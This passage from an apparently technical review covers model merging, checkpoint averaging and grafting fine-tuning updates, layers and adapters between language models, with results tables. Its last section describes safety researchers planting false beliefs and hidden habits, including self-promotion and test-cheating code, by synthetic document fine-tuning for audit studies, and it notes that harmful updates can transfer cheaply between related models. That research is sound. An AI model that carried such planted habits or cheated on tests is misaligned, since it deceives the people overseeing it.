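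It's less clear whether the merges beat the best single fine-tune. Hitit and colleagues report that merges of four or more fine-tunes usually did for every base model except Llama 3.1 8B, where the merge of all twelve fell 0.58 points short. But the "best" fine-tune they use for Qwen3 4B scored 54.5, and their figures show that 75 percent of the individual fine-tunes scored higher. The actual best must have beaten the base model's 55.3, and the merge of all twelve reached only about 56.2.

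The benchmarks also miss much of what the fine-tunes had learned, since none of the sixteen tests programming or controlling a house. The study therefore shows that merging random fine-tunes is a poor way to improve general knowledge and reasoning, but not how merging affects their specialized skills.

### Merging specialists

Merging preserves much more when each model has learned a distinct skill and the test measures those skills. Hitit and colleagues found a first sign of this in a smaller experiment with three medical and three mathematical fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. Merging all six by task arithmetic or TIES gave about the same scores in each field as merging only the three from that field. This shows that the two fields hardly interfere with each other, but the comparison doesn't include the individual fine-tunes, so it doesn't measure how much of their skill was lost in merging.

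In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, measured that loss directly. They took four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train several specialists from each. One set of three covered mathematics, following instructions and querying databases. The other consisted of three agents, which act step by step in a simulated environment: one does household tasks in a text-based world, one shops online and one queries databases. The researchers then combined each set into a single model and calculated how much of the specialists' improvement it had kept:

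recovery = 100 × (sum of the combined model's gains over the base) / (sum of the best specialist's gains over the base)

Both sums include the benchmarks for the skills in that set. A score of 0 means the combined model is no better than the base, and 100 means it matches the specialists overall.

Xie and colleagues compared merging with several kinds of distillation, including two that large developers use. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates a fixed collection of the specialists' successful answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the specialists show it, token by token, which continuations they would have preferred. The table gives the recovery for each:

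| Model | Mixed skills: merging | Mixed skills: supervised | Mixed skills: on-policy | Agents: merging | Agents: supervised | Agents: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.2 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 99.7 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 77.6 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 101.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

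On the mixed skills, merging matched or beat distillation for every model except the smallest. On the three agent skills, which overlap more, merging fell well behind for every model except the largest.

The models merged here had improved much more beforehand than those in the test of random fine-tunes. On held-out validation tasks, the Qwen3 8B specialists had gained 56 points in the household world and 70 in online shopping, and the merged model kept both gains in full. Random public fine-tunes usually have no comparable gains on general benchmarks that a merge could preserve.

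These results depended on well-chosen coefficients. A plain average of the Qwen3 8B specialists recovered only about half of their gains on the validation tasks, as expected when averaging cuts each task vector to a third. Larger coefficients did better up to a point. With the mixed skills, a mathematics coefficient of 1.3 kept 83 percent of the mathematics gain, but 1.6 left the merged model about 36 points worse than the base in mathematics. For the Ministral agents, a coefficient of 0.7 for all three kept nearly all of the household skill but left the model worse at database queries than before any of this training. Xie and colleagues tried 64 configurations for these agents alone.

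Even so, merging takes little computation. Calculating the merged weights took minutes on an ordinary processor, although testing the candidates required graphics processors. For Qwen3 8B, supervised fine-tuning on the mixed skills took 26 hours of processor time on expensive B200 chips, excluding the time to generate the specialists' answers. On-policy distillation took 383 hours. Merging also damaged abilities outside the specialists' fields slightly less than supervised fine-tuning did, with an average loss of 2.7 points compared with 3.6.

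DeepSeek's claim that distillation avoids the losses of merging therefore holds for only some combinations of skills. However, Xie and colleagues tested fewer specialists and far smaller models than DeepSeek. Distillation can also pass skills from a larger model to a smaller one. When Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-weight specialists to teach a 1.7-billion-weight student the agent tasks, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99 percent of the gains, but the student lost almost 15 points in other fields.

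### When merges collapse

Some combinations of skills fail badly. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight models of 0.3 to 14 billion weights on eight short language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They then merged the eight fine-tunes of each model and calculated the loss on each task relative to the specialist:

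loss = (merged model's score / specialist's score − 1) × 100 percent

When Cao and colleagues averaged the fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent on film reviews, but from 88.0 to 63.2 percent on recognising duplicate questions and from 78.9 to 19.7 percent on WNLI, a small test of understanding pronouns. They also merged 25 random groups of eight adapters for Mistral 7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30 percent, and only one group stayed within 10 percent of the specialists.

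The same tasks tended to fail regardless of the merging method, and statistical tests found a strong effect of the task and no significant effect of the method. But the method can still matter. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average loss was about 17 percent with averaging and task arithmetic but 63 percent with DARE. The DARE merge scored exactly 0 on two tasks with only two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right, so it had probably stopped producing valid answers.

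Averaging and task arithmetic scored nearly the same throughout most of the experiment, which suggests that here too the software divided the sum by the number of models. If so, each specialist contributed only an eighth of its changes, and dilution may explain some of the collapse. Xie and colleagues avoided this by tuning a separate coefficient for each specialist, though they had only three to combine.

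Cao and colleagues looked for a way to predict which combinations will fail. They found that differences in how the specialists represent the same input in their hidden layers predicted the losses much better than conflicts between their weights did. Measures of weight conflict, such as the share of weights that two fine-tunes have pushed in opposite directions or the cosine similarity of their task vectors, hardly correlated with the losses.

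They also derived a theoretical limit from this idea. If Δ is the largest distance between the specialists' internal representations and each representation has d numbers, they put the smallest achievable error, as a squared distance, at

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

For large d this is about half of Δ². It can only describe the worst arrangement of several models, because the midpoint between two models' representations is at a squared distance of only Δ²/4 from each. Still, it is useful advice to run the specialists on the same inputs before merging and see how far their internal states differ.

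The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to merge. Yadav and colleagues, in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2025), tested Google's PaLM models with up to 64 billion weights and found that larger ones were easier to merge. Xie and colleagues likewise recovered 99 percent of the specialists' gains with Qwen3 8B but 87 percent with Qwen3 1.7B, averaged over both sets of skills. Cao and colleagues, however, found that the mean loss from averaging Qwen2.5 models rose from 13.7 percent at 3 billion weights to 17.4 percent at 7 billion and 19.0 percent at 14 billion.

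### How long to train the specialists

Developers normally stop fine-tuning when a model does best on held-out data, because further training makes it memorise its examples. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler tested whether this is also the best time to stop before a merge in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026). They trained adapters for mathematics, code, instructions, languages and safety on three small Qwen3.5 models. They saved each adapter at eight points, from 0.25 to 5 times the usual stopping time, and merged the five adapters saved at each point.

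The best training time for the specialists depended on the merging method. Plain averaging worked best when they had trained for only 25 to 75 percent of the usual time, and its accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points when they trained for five times as long as usual. TIES worked best with specialists trained for 1.5 to 5 times as long as usual, which raised its accuracy by 2.5 to 8.7 points over stopping at the normal time. DARE combined with TIES was less sensitive to training time but also did slightly better with long training.

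Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to noise from overtraining. A specialist trained for longer learns its task more thoroughly but also picks up quirks of its training examples. Averaging passes some of every specialist's quirks on to the merged model, while TIES removes changes that are small or that go in the opposite direction to those of most other specialists. The loss barriers between the specialists grew with training but stayed below 0.35, so even the longest-trained adapters remained fairly compatible.

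Horoi and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported partly conflicting results. They studied image models and older language models, and found that overtraining makes merges worse with TIES and DARE as well. Kozodoi and colleagues point to differences in model size and adapter width as possible reasons. Their results come from one model family and one training recipe, so it would be premature to overtrain every specialist meant for a TIES merge.

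### Averaging checkpoints during development

Developers also merge models that nobody outside the company sees. The most routine merge averages several checkpoints from a single pretraining run, which are almost certain to be compatible.

Averaging helps because training is noisy. The size of each update depends on the learning rate, and while this rate is high, the weights keep jumping around good values without settling. If a good value for a weight is 1.0 and the weight alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, averaging gives 1.0. Developers usually get the same benefit by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

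Averaging checkpoints is closely related to lowering the learning rate during training. In an equal average of three successive checkpoints, the change from the first to the second is scaled by two-thirds, because two of the three checkpoints contain it, and the change from the second to the third is scaled by one-third. Later changes therefore count for less, as they would if the learning rate had been falling.

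The Korean company SK Telecom made the released base model of A.X K2, which has 688 billion weights, by averaging its last six checkpoints (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The checkpoints were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, so they spanned only about 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens. The company counted later checkpoints more heavily and reports that the averaged model consistently did better than any of the six.

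NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives more detailed measurements, from a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens. The company saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on a set of twelve benchmarks. Choosing the best of three on the same benchmarks inflates the gain a little, but probably not by 2 to 4 points.

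The averages also saved computing power. To find out how good an unfinished model would be, a developer normally has to copy it and train the copy further with a falling learning rate. NVIDIA estimates that averaging could replace about four such trials, which would together use 4 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the computation for pretraining. The averages' advantage largely disappeared during the last 5 trillion tokens, when the company lowered the learning rate in the main run. NVIDIA still chose an average spanning 500 billion tokens of training as the final base model.

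### Whether merging creates new abilities

The formulas limit what merging can produce. A task-arithmetic merge of two fine-tunes is the base model plus a multiple of each task vector. The person merging them chooses only two numbers, even if the model has billions of weights, so all the possible merges lie on a single plane.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, tested how much this restriction hurts performance. They merged models for nine image-recognition tasks and for four language tasks, and used a small set of labelled examples to search for the best coefficients. They then trained the merged model directly on the same examples, which let every weight of the image models change. Direct training consistently did better than searching for coefficients, even with only one example for each class of image.

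For one of the image models, this training raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method it started from. Yang and colleagues split the change in the weights into a part that some choice of merging coefficients could have produced and a part that none could. The first part alone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the second. On the image tasks, training the original base model on these examples also beat merging by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE with the best coefficients. Anyone with labelled examples and the means to train on them may therefore get better results than from merging alone.

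Merged models sometimes beat their sources. On the validation questions of Xie and colleagues, the merged Qwen3.5 4B gained 19 points in mathematics over the base model, while the mathematics specialist gained 12. The other two specialists had probably learned something that also helps with mathematics, such as following the instructions in a question more carefully. Across all the skills in that set, however, the merged model's advantage on the final tests was under 2 percent of the specialists' gains, which is within the margin of error.

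Combining existing skills can produce an ability that is new in practice. Yang and colleagues list transferring abilities between languages among the uses of merging. Merging a model that knows Korean well with one that is good at mathematics might produce a model that solves mathematics problems written in Korean better than either original, even though the merge would add no new knowledge of mathematics or Korean.

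On present evidence, merging mostly collects and combines abilities that training has already produced. Someone who wants a dangerous ability can't get it by merging models that all lack it. But if one compatible fine-tune has the ability, merging can add it to a more capable related model with very little computation. Testing the two models separately may also miss a danger that arises only when one model has the skills of both.

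## Moving layers and fine-tuning updates from one model to another

Unlike merging, which blends whole models, grafting moves a single part, such as a fine-tuning update, an adapter or a run of layers, from a donor model to a host, which may be newer or larger. If the two models have the same shape and closely related weights, adding or copying the part is often enough. Otherwise, someone first has to work out how the two models' internals correspond, and so far only a fraction of the skill has transferred.

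### Adding an old update to a new model

When a developer releases a new version of a base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old version has to decide whether to repeat the work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a shortcut. They added the old version's task vector to the new base model, N:

N + (θ₁ − θ₀)

The main test used Meta's Llama 3.0 8B as θ₀, the assistant Meta had made from it as θ₁, and the base model of Llama 3.1 8B as N. A reverse test added the newer update to the older base model. The table gives the scores on four tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, GSM8K has school-level math word problems, MATH has competition math problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

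| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 update | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant (Meta) | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 update | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.0 assistant (Meta) | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

With the Llama 3.0 update, the Llama 3.1 base model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own assistant. On MATH it scored 29.9, about the same as the Llama 3.0 assistant and far below the Llama 3.1 assistant's 50.3. The Llama 3.0 base model with the Llama 3.1 update reached 44.7. Most of the difference between Meta's two assistants evidently came from post-training and transferred with the update. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was an exception. The Llama 3.0 base model with the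 Llama 3.1 update scored 25.9 on it, although both assistants scored above 31.

Updates made outside Meta transferred about as well. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, was post-trained in three stages: imitating worked answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues calculated the total update after each stage and added it to the Llama 3.0 base model. The resulting models scored 71.8, 81.1 and 85.1 on GSM8K, each within 5 points of the Tülu model that supplied the update.

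They also moved smaller updates between finished assistants. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 assistant on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the resulting weight changes to the Llama 3.1 assistant. On a translated version of MMLU, the Llama 3.1 assistant's Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 assistant, and its Malagasy score rose from 27.6 to 32.3. Its Sinhala score fell from 33.0 to 32.3, because it was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 assistant.

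Simple addition would be very unlikely to work this well unless corresponding weights had similar roles in the two base models. Llama 3.1 8B therefore probably descends from Llama 3.0 8B, or both descend from the same earlier checkpoint.

### How close the two models must be

To see when addition fails, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developer has published checkpoints from the whole of pretraining. They chose five. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the long first stage of pretraining. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of a second stage of only 12,000 steps, which used better text and more science and mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then added each of the five updates to the other four checkpoints. The table shows the accuracy on GSM8K:

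| Update added | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Host 4 | Host 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
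| Host's own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 did about as well with the update from checkpoint 4 as with its own fine-tuning, since the difference of 1.6 points is within the margin of error for a test of about 1,300 questions. With the update from checkpoint 1, its accuracy fell from 65.5 to 19.6 percent, so a badly matched update can destroy skill the host already had.

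Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close and linearly connected, and that stronger hosts benefit more from a transferred update. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects, because the strongest hosts, checkpoints 4 and 5, are only 6,000 steps apart, whereas the first three are about 300,000 steps apart. The number of steps doesn't explain everything, though, since checkpoint 3 is also only about 6,000 steps from checkpoint 4 yet gained nothing from its update, perhaps because the training text changed between them or because checkpoint 3 was too weak to use it. The table shows how well the transfers worked, but not the loss along the path between checkpoints.

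Instruction-following transferred to an earlier checkpoint better than mathematics did. When the researchers added the full post-training update from the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3, its IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the official assistant's 75.6. Its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with the assistant's 85.3. Following instructions may require little of the underlying model, while mathematics depends on knowledge that checkpoint 3 had not yet learned. The same update was useless on a much earlier checkpoint that still answered MMLU questions no better than chance.

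A poor match matters less to someone who can fine-tune the result further. After more fine-tuning, checkpoint 5 with the update from checkpoint 1 recovered from 19.6 to 78.6 percent, 3 points higher than it reached with fine-tuning alone. Part of this advantage may come from training on the same examples twice, once to make the update and once after adding it.

The weight changes from a harmful fine-tune of an old release may therefore work on the next release with almost no extra effort, if the developer built the new release from the old weights. Developers can remove this shortcut by training the new release from random weights.

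### Copying whole layers

A person can also replace only some of the host's layers with the donor's. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tested which layers are worth copying. It used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set had a base model, an ordinary assistant and a model trained for long reasoning, all of the same shape.

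The researchers ran 87 competition problems through the base and reasoning models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, at 11 places in each layer. For each model, they measured how similar the activations at each place were to those at every other place. They reduced these similarities to one coordinate per place, using a technique that neuroscientists apply to brain scans, and picked the run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the two models. This run made up 15 to 35 percent of the layers, depending on the model.

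Finally, they copied every weight in these layers from the reasoning model into the ordinary assistant, without any training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems. It rose by 4.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American school competition, and by 5.1 points on the 2025 edition. When they instead copied runs of the same length that didn't overlap with these layers, accuracy fell on average.

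Grafting the chosen layers also did less damage. The assistants still solved 91.9 percent of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2 percent after the non-overlapping grafts. They also solved 18.1 percent of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0 percent after the non-overlapping grafts.

These averages come from small tests, since each AIME edition has 30 problems. On AIME 2024, two of the six assistants got slightly worse. On 413 other problems, which the researchers had not used to choose the layers, five of the six improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points and the sixth lost 1 point.

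Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The grafted models wrote longer solutions on average, and Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this by adding the word "Wait" whenever an ungrafted assistant stopped early. On the 87 problems, two of the five assistants tested did better with the shorter version of this method than with the graft, but on AIME, four of the five did better with the graft.

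The size of the change in a layer's weights did not indicate which layers to copy. It had almost no correlation with the difference in coordinates, and grafts placed by the size of the weight change did worse in all 18 combinations of model and test. Someone therefore can't find the layers behind a skill just by comparing two weight files.

The same procedure worked on a medical model built on the Llama 3.1 8B assistant. Copying six of its 32 layers into the assistant raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2 to 69.6 percent, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0. When Lee and colleagues instead put the assistant's six layers into the medical model, its accuracy stayed about the same, at 73.8 percent. The medical model kept its skill without the layers that had improved the assistant, so deleting or resetting the layers from which a skill can be copied is not a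 reliable way to remove it.

### Combining a language with a skill

Different layers of a language model seem to do somewhat different jobs. Studies of models trained mostly on English suggest that the first layers turn text in other languages into an internal form close to English, and the last layers turn the result back into the original language. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) used this division to build models that solve mathematics problems in languages for which they had no mathematics training data.

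Researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. They first tried to isolate the mathematical skill by keeping only the largest weight changes. This failed because preserving the full skill required keeping the changes to at least 70 percent of the weights. But resetting the first five and last two layers of the mathematics model to their original values did not reduce its mathematical skill, so those layers could be used for the other language.

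The combined model takes its first three to five layers and up to two of its last layers from the language specialist, and its middle layers from the mathematics specialist. Between these sections, the researchers could use one or two layers averaged from both specialists, although this made no clear difference. They also averaged the input and output matrices, which lie outside the layers.

On school-level problems in the four languages, the combined models did about 10 percent better on average than either specialist or a plain average of the two. In Swahili, they also beat models fine-tuned on a mixture of Swahili and mathematics data. Both specialists came from the same base model and had trained only briefly, so their layers were still compatible. Bandarkar and colleagues expect the averaged layers to become necessary after longer training.

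### Duplicating layers to enlarge a model

Developers can also copy layers within a single model to make it deeper, which researchers call depth up-scaling. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) compares several ways of enlarging Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 48 layers, which raises the number of weights from 8 billion to 11.5 billion.

One method, SOLAR, places the last 24 layers of a 32-layer model on top of its first 24, so that layers 9 to 24 appear twice. This changes the model's output, and the developer then has to train all 48 layers to make them work together.

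Another method, LLaMA PRO, inserts a copy after every second layer but sets the copy's output matrices to zero. Each layer only adds its result to the list of numbers that runs through the model, so the list passes through the copy unchanged, and the enlarged model initially gives exactly the same answers as the original. The developer then trains only the new layers, so the model can learn new material without overwriting what it learned earlier.

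A new layer can also start as the average of its two neighbours. This has the same problem as averaging separate models, because the seventh unit of one layer has no particular relation to the seventh unit of the next. Cao and colleagues match the units of neighbouring layers before averaging the layers, set the output matrices to zero as LLaMA PRO does, and train the new layers on 1.5 billion tokens of web text. They report better overall results than with plain copying or averaging.

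Copying the layers adds no ability by itself, and any improvement comes from the later training. An enlarged model has a different shape from related models, so standard merging programs can't average its weights with theirs. If the developer trained only the new layers, the original layers are still in the file and anyone can extract them.

### Carrying an update to a model of a different width

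If two models use internal vectors of different lengths, their weight matrices have different sizes, so one model's update can't be added to the other. Padding the smaller matrix with zeros makes the addition possible but not useful, because the donor's first coordinate is still unrelated to the host's first. A useful transfer requires working out how the two models' coordinates correspond.

Experiments with model stitching suggest that a simple correspondence often exists between the activations of different networks. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freezes both parts and trains only a small connecting layer between them. If the combination performs well, a simple map can convert the first network's activations into a form that the second network's later layers can use. For two models whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, the connecting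 layer can be a single matrix of about 17 million weights.

THESEUS uses a correspondence of this kind to move a task vector without splitting up the host model. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which treats each matrix in the donor separately and starts from that matrix's part of the task vector, τ_A.

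First, a program runs the same examples through the donor and the host, both without the fine-tuning, and records what goes into and comes out of the matrix in each model. The recorded activations form two tables, H_A for the donor and H_B for the host. Each row is one position in the text or image and each column is one coordinate. The program then looks for the matrix T that makes the donor's activations most like the host's:

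minimise ‖H_A T − H_B‖², with TTᵀ = I

The condition TTᵀ = I means that T may rotate or reflect the donor's coordinates, or place them inside a larger space, but may not stretch them. This problem has an exact solution, so no training is necessary. The program multiplies H_Aᵀ by H_B, splits the result into standard factors UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and sets T = UVᵀ. It does this once for the inputs, which gives T_in, and once for the outputs, which gives T_out. The update for the host is then

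τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

If the donor's matrix is 768 by 768 and the host's is 896 by 896, T_in and T_out each have 768 rows and 896 columns, and τ_B comes out as 896 by 896, as it should. (The paper's main formula has the transposes the other way round, which doesn't fit the sizes it gives. The form above follows from its own derivation.)

For example, suppose that the donor's matrix has two inputs and two outputs and the host's has three of each. The donor's first and second inputs correspond to the host's third and first, and the donor's two outputs correspond to the host's second and third. If τ_A has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.05), then τ_B has the rows

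(0, 0, 0), (0.1, 0, 0.2) and (−0.05, 0, −0.1)

The same four numbers appear in new positions, so the update keeps its size. In a real model, each of the donor's coordinates corresponds to a mixture of many of the host's, but the update still keeps its size if the host is at least as wide as the donor. If the host is narrower, part of the update is lost.

The last step multiplies τ_B by a coefficient and adds the result to the host. Rinaldi and colleagues chose the coefficient with labelled examples, though in one series of tests results were only about 2 points lower with a coefficient of 1, which needs no labels.

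The main tests of THESEUS used CLIP, a type of model that matches images with descriptions. The host was wider than the donor and had been trained on different images. Its average accuracy on eight recognition tasks was 58.8 percent. THESEUS raised this by 5.8 points with one batch of 32 sample images, by 7.8 with two batches and by 10.7 with fifty. Fine-tuning the host raised it by 31.6 points. Padding the update with zeros lowered accuracy slightly.

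The ban on stretching was essential. With few examples, many different maps fit the recorded activations equally well, and some of them magnify directions that barely appear in the examples. When the researchers removed the ban and calculated the best-fitting update directly from one batch, the host lost 16.4 points.

They also moved updates from a 12-layer donor image model to a 24-layer host. To match the number of layers, they inserted a new layer after each of the donor's layers, usually the average of its two neighbours. The enlarged donor's accuracy fell to 8.5 percent, but the update calculated from it still raised the host's accuracy by 6.6 points. Fine-tuning would have raised it by 21 points.

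The tests on language models used T5, an older family from Google. Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates for five tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, from a model with 3 billion weights to a host with about 0.8 billion. They then froze the host and trained a small classifier on top of it. With 20 batches of examples, average accuracy was 79.9 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for a classifier on the host without the update. With 100 batches, the advantage shrank to about 4 points. When they reused the donor's classifier instead of training a new one, the host reached at most 58.8 percent, compared with 91.1 percent when it was fully fine-tuned.

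### Models of the same shape with different pretraining

Separately pretrained models can have matrices of the same sizes, but simply adding one model's fine-tuning update to another's weights does almost nothing. In tests by Rinaldi and colleagues on five image tasks, this raised a CLIP model's average accuracy from 54.4 to 54.8 percent.

Their method GradFix did much better. It keeps only the entries of the task vector whose sign suits the host, as determined by a majority vote over the labelled examples. With one example per class, it reached 64.5 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for full fine-tuning. Since the examples also give the host information about the task, the fair comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same few images, which reached about 60 percent. The donor's update therefore did contribute, but with five examples per class its advantage over ordinary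 fine-tuning fell from about 4.6 points to 2.6.

The researchers also tried using signs from the host's full fine-tuning, which nobody would have in practice. Filtering the donor's update with these signs gave 85.7 percent. Also reversing the sign of every mismatched entry gave 92.9 percent, almost as good as fine-tuning. Better estimates of the signs could therefore improve the method a great deal, although much of the useful information in this test may have come from the host's signs rather than the donor.

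THESEUS also works on models of equal width. On eight image tasks, THESEUS and GradFix both raised accuracy from 60 to about 71 percent with one example per class. With 20 examples per class, THESEUS reached 75.5 percent and GradFix 73.7.

On five language tasks, GradFix raised the accuracy of Flan-T5 from 43.5 to 58.5 percent, using T5 v1.1 as the donor and 50 examples per class. Fine-tuning gave 89.4 percent. Google made Flan-T5 by further training a T5 v1.1 model, so this result doesn't show that the method works between unrelated language models.

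### Moving adapters to a close relative

Adapters are the easiest updates to collect, because people publish them as small separate files. An adapter's first matrix, A, takes as input the activations of the model it was trained on, and a different model produces different activations. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tries to correct for this. The donor is Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, and the host is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 to handle images as well.

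They run the same text through both models and fit a matrix T that translates the host's activations, X_H, into the donor's, X_D:

X_H T ≈ X_D

Replacing A with ATᵀ then makes the adapter respond to the host roughly as it did to the donor. Unlike THESEUS, this method allows T to stretch as well as rotate, and limits extreme values with a penalty. The same set of matrices works for every adapter moved between the two models.

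The translated adapter is a starting point for further training. For each new task, a program picks the most relevant of 28 published adapters by comparing descriptions, and Dinh and colleagues then train the translated version on up to 3,000 examples. Average accuracy over ten text tasks was 83.3 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for adapters trained from a random start. They also tested the old adapters without translation, but in only one task order, where the untranslated adapters reached 83.0 percent and the translated ones 83.7 percent.

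The benefit is therefore small, and most of it doesn't depend on the translation. This is plausible because the host's language layers began as copies of the donor's. The researchers always trained the adapters further, so the results don't show how well a translated adapter works without that training.

### What each method needs

| Method | Taken from the donor | Suitable hosts | Sample data | Training after the transfer |
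|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a task vector | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Same shape, closely related weights | None | None |
| Copying layers | The layers | Same shape and base model | None to copy, some to choose the layers | None |
| Duplicating layers | The model's own layers | The model itself | New training text | Yes |
| THESEUS | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Different width or pretraining | Unlabelled examples, usually some labelled ones | None |
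| GradFix | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Same shape, different pretraining | A few labelled examples | None, but the host must compute gradients |
| GRAFT | An adapter and the model it was trained on | A close relative with the same tokenizer | Text to fit the translation, labelled examples for the task | Yes |

All of these methods need the host's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a model that its developer offers only online. For open-weight models, the main limit is whether the two models share ancestry. Size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle between related models, since Nutter and colleagues grafted new beliefs into a model with 284 billion weights.

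The evidence for transfer between separately pretrained models comes from image classifiers and T5. None of these experiments moved a skill from one family of modern assistants to another, such as from Llama to Qwen. Different tokenizers are one reason this is harder. THESEUS and GRAFT compare activations at matching positions in a text, and the positions no longer match if the two models split the text into different tokens. Dinh and colleagues point out that transfer between models such as Llama and Qwen would also require a new pairing of their parts, which they did not attempt. The language tests in THESEUS and GradFix mostly involved choosing between a few labels. In the one writing task, summarising news articles, THESEUS raised the host's score from 0.105 to at most 0.144, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 0.282.

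For now, a person who has plenty of training examples for a skill is better off fine-tuning an unrelated host than moving an update into it. Moving the update makes more sense if the examples are secret, expensive or lost, because the donor's weights may then be the only available record of what the donor learned from them.

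## How beliefs, values and misalignment travel with weights

Besides skills such as mathematics or a language, a weight update can carry what a model treats as true, what it favours and how it behaves under pressure. Researchers have added such updates to other models to transfer a developer's chosen values and a tendency to give harmful answers. Both are easier to transfer between models that share an ancestor. A student model trained on a teacher model's text can also pick up such traits even when the text is unrelated to them, though this happens mostly when the two models started from the same weights.

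### Teaching a model invented facts

Safety researchers sometimes want a model with a known false belief or hidden habit, for example to test whether an audit can uncover it. They often create one by synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, company messages and reports that treat the belief as true, and the researchers train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

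Ideally, a developer trains the model on the documents before post-training, but then has to repeat post-training for every new set of documents. The usual shortcut is to train the finished assistant directly. Nutter and colleagues compared this with grafting, which trains an adapter on the base model and then adds it to the finished assistant.

Their main test used four habits from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. The habits included self-promotion, concern for animal welfare and writing code that cheats on tests. The documents also mention invented companies, people and products. To measure belief, the researchers asked each model whether a name was real or fictional and recorded the probability it gave to "real". They tested names invented in the documents, real names such as Princess Diana, and made-up names that the documents never mention. They also had the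 models choose between two items at a time from a set of 500, and scored how decisive the choices were, from 0 for a coin toss to 100 for complete certainty.

| Average over four habits | Qwen3-14B: original | Trained directly | Grafted | Llama-3.3-70B: original | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' names | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
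| Gap in belief between real and made-up names | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
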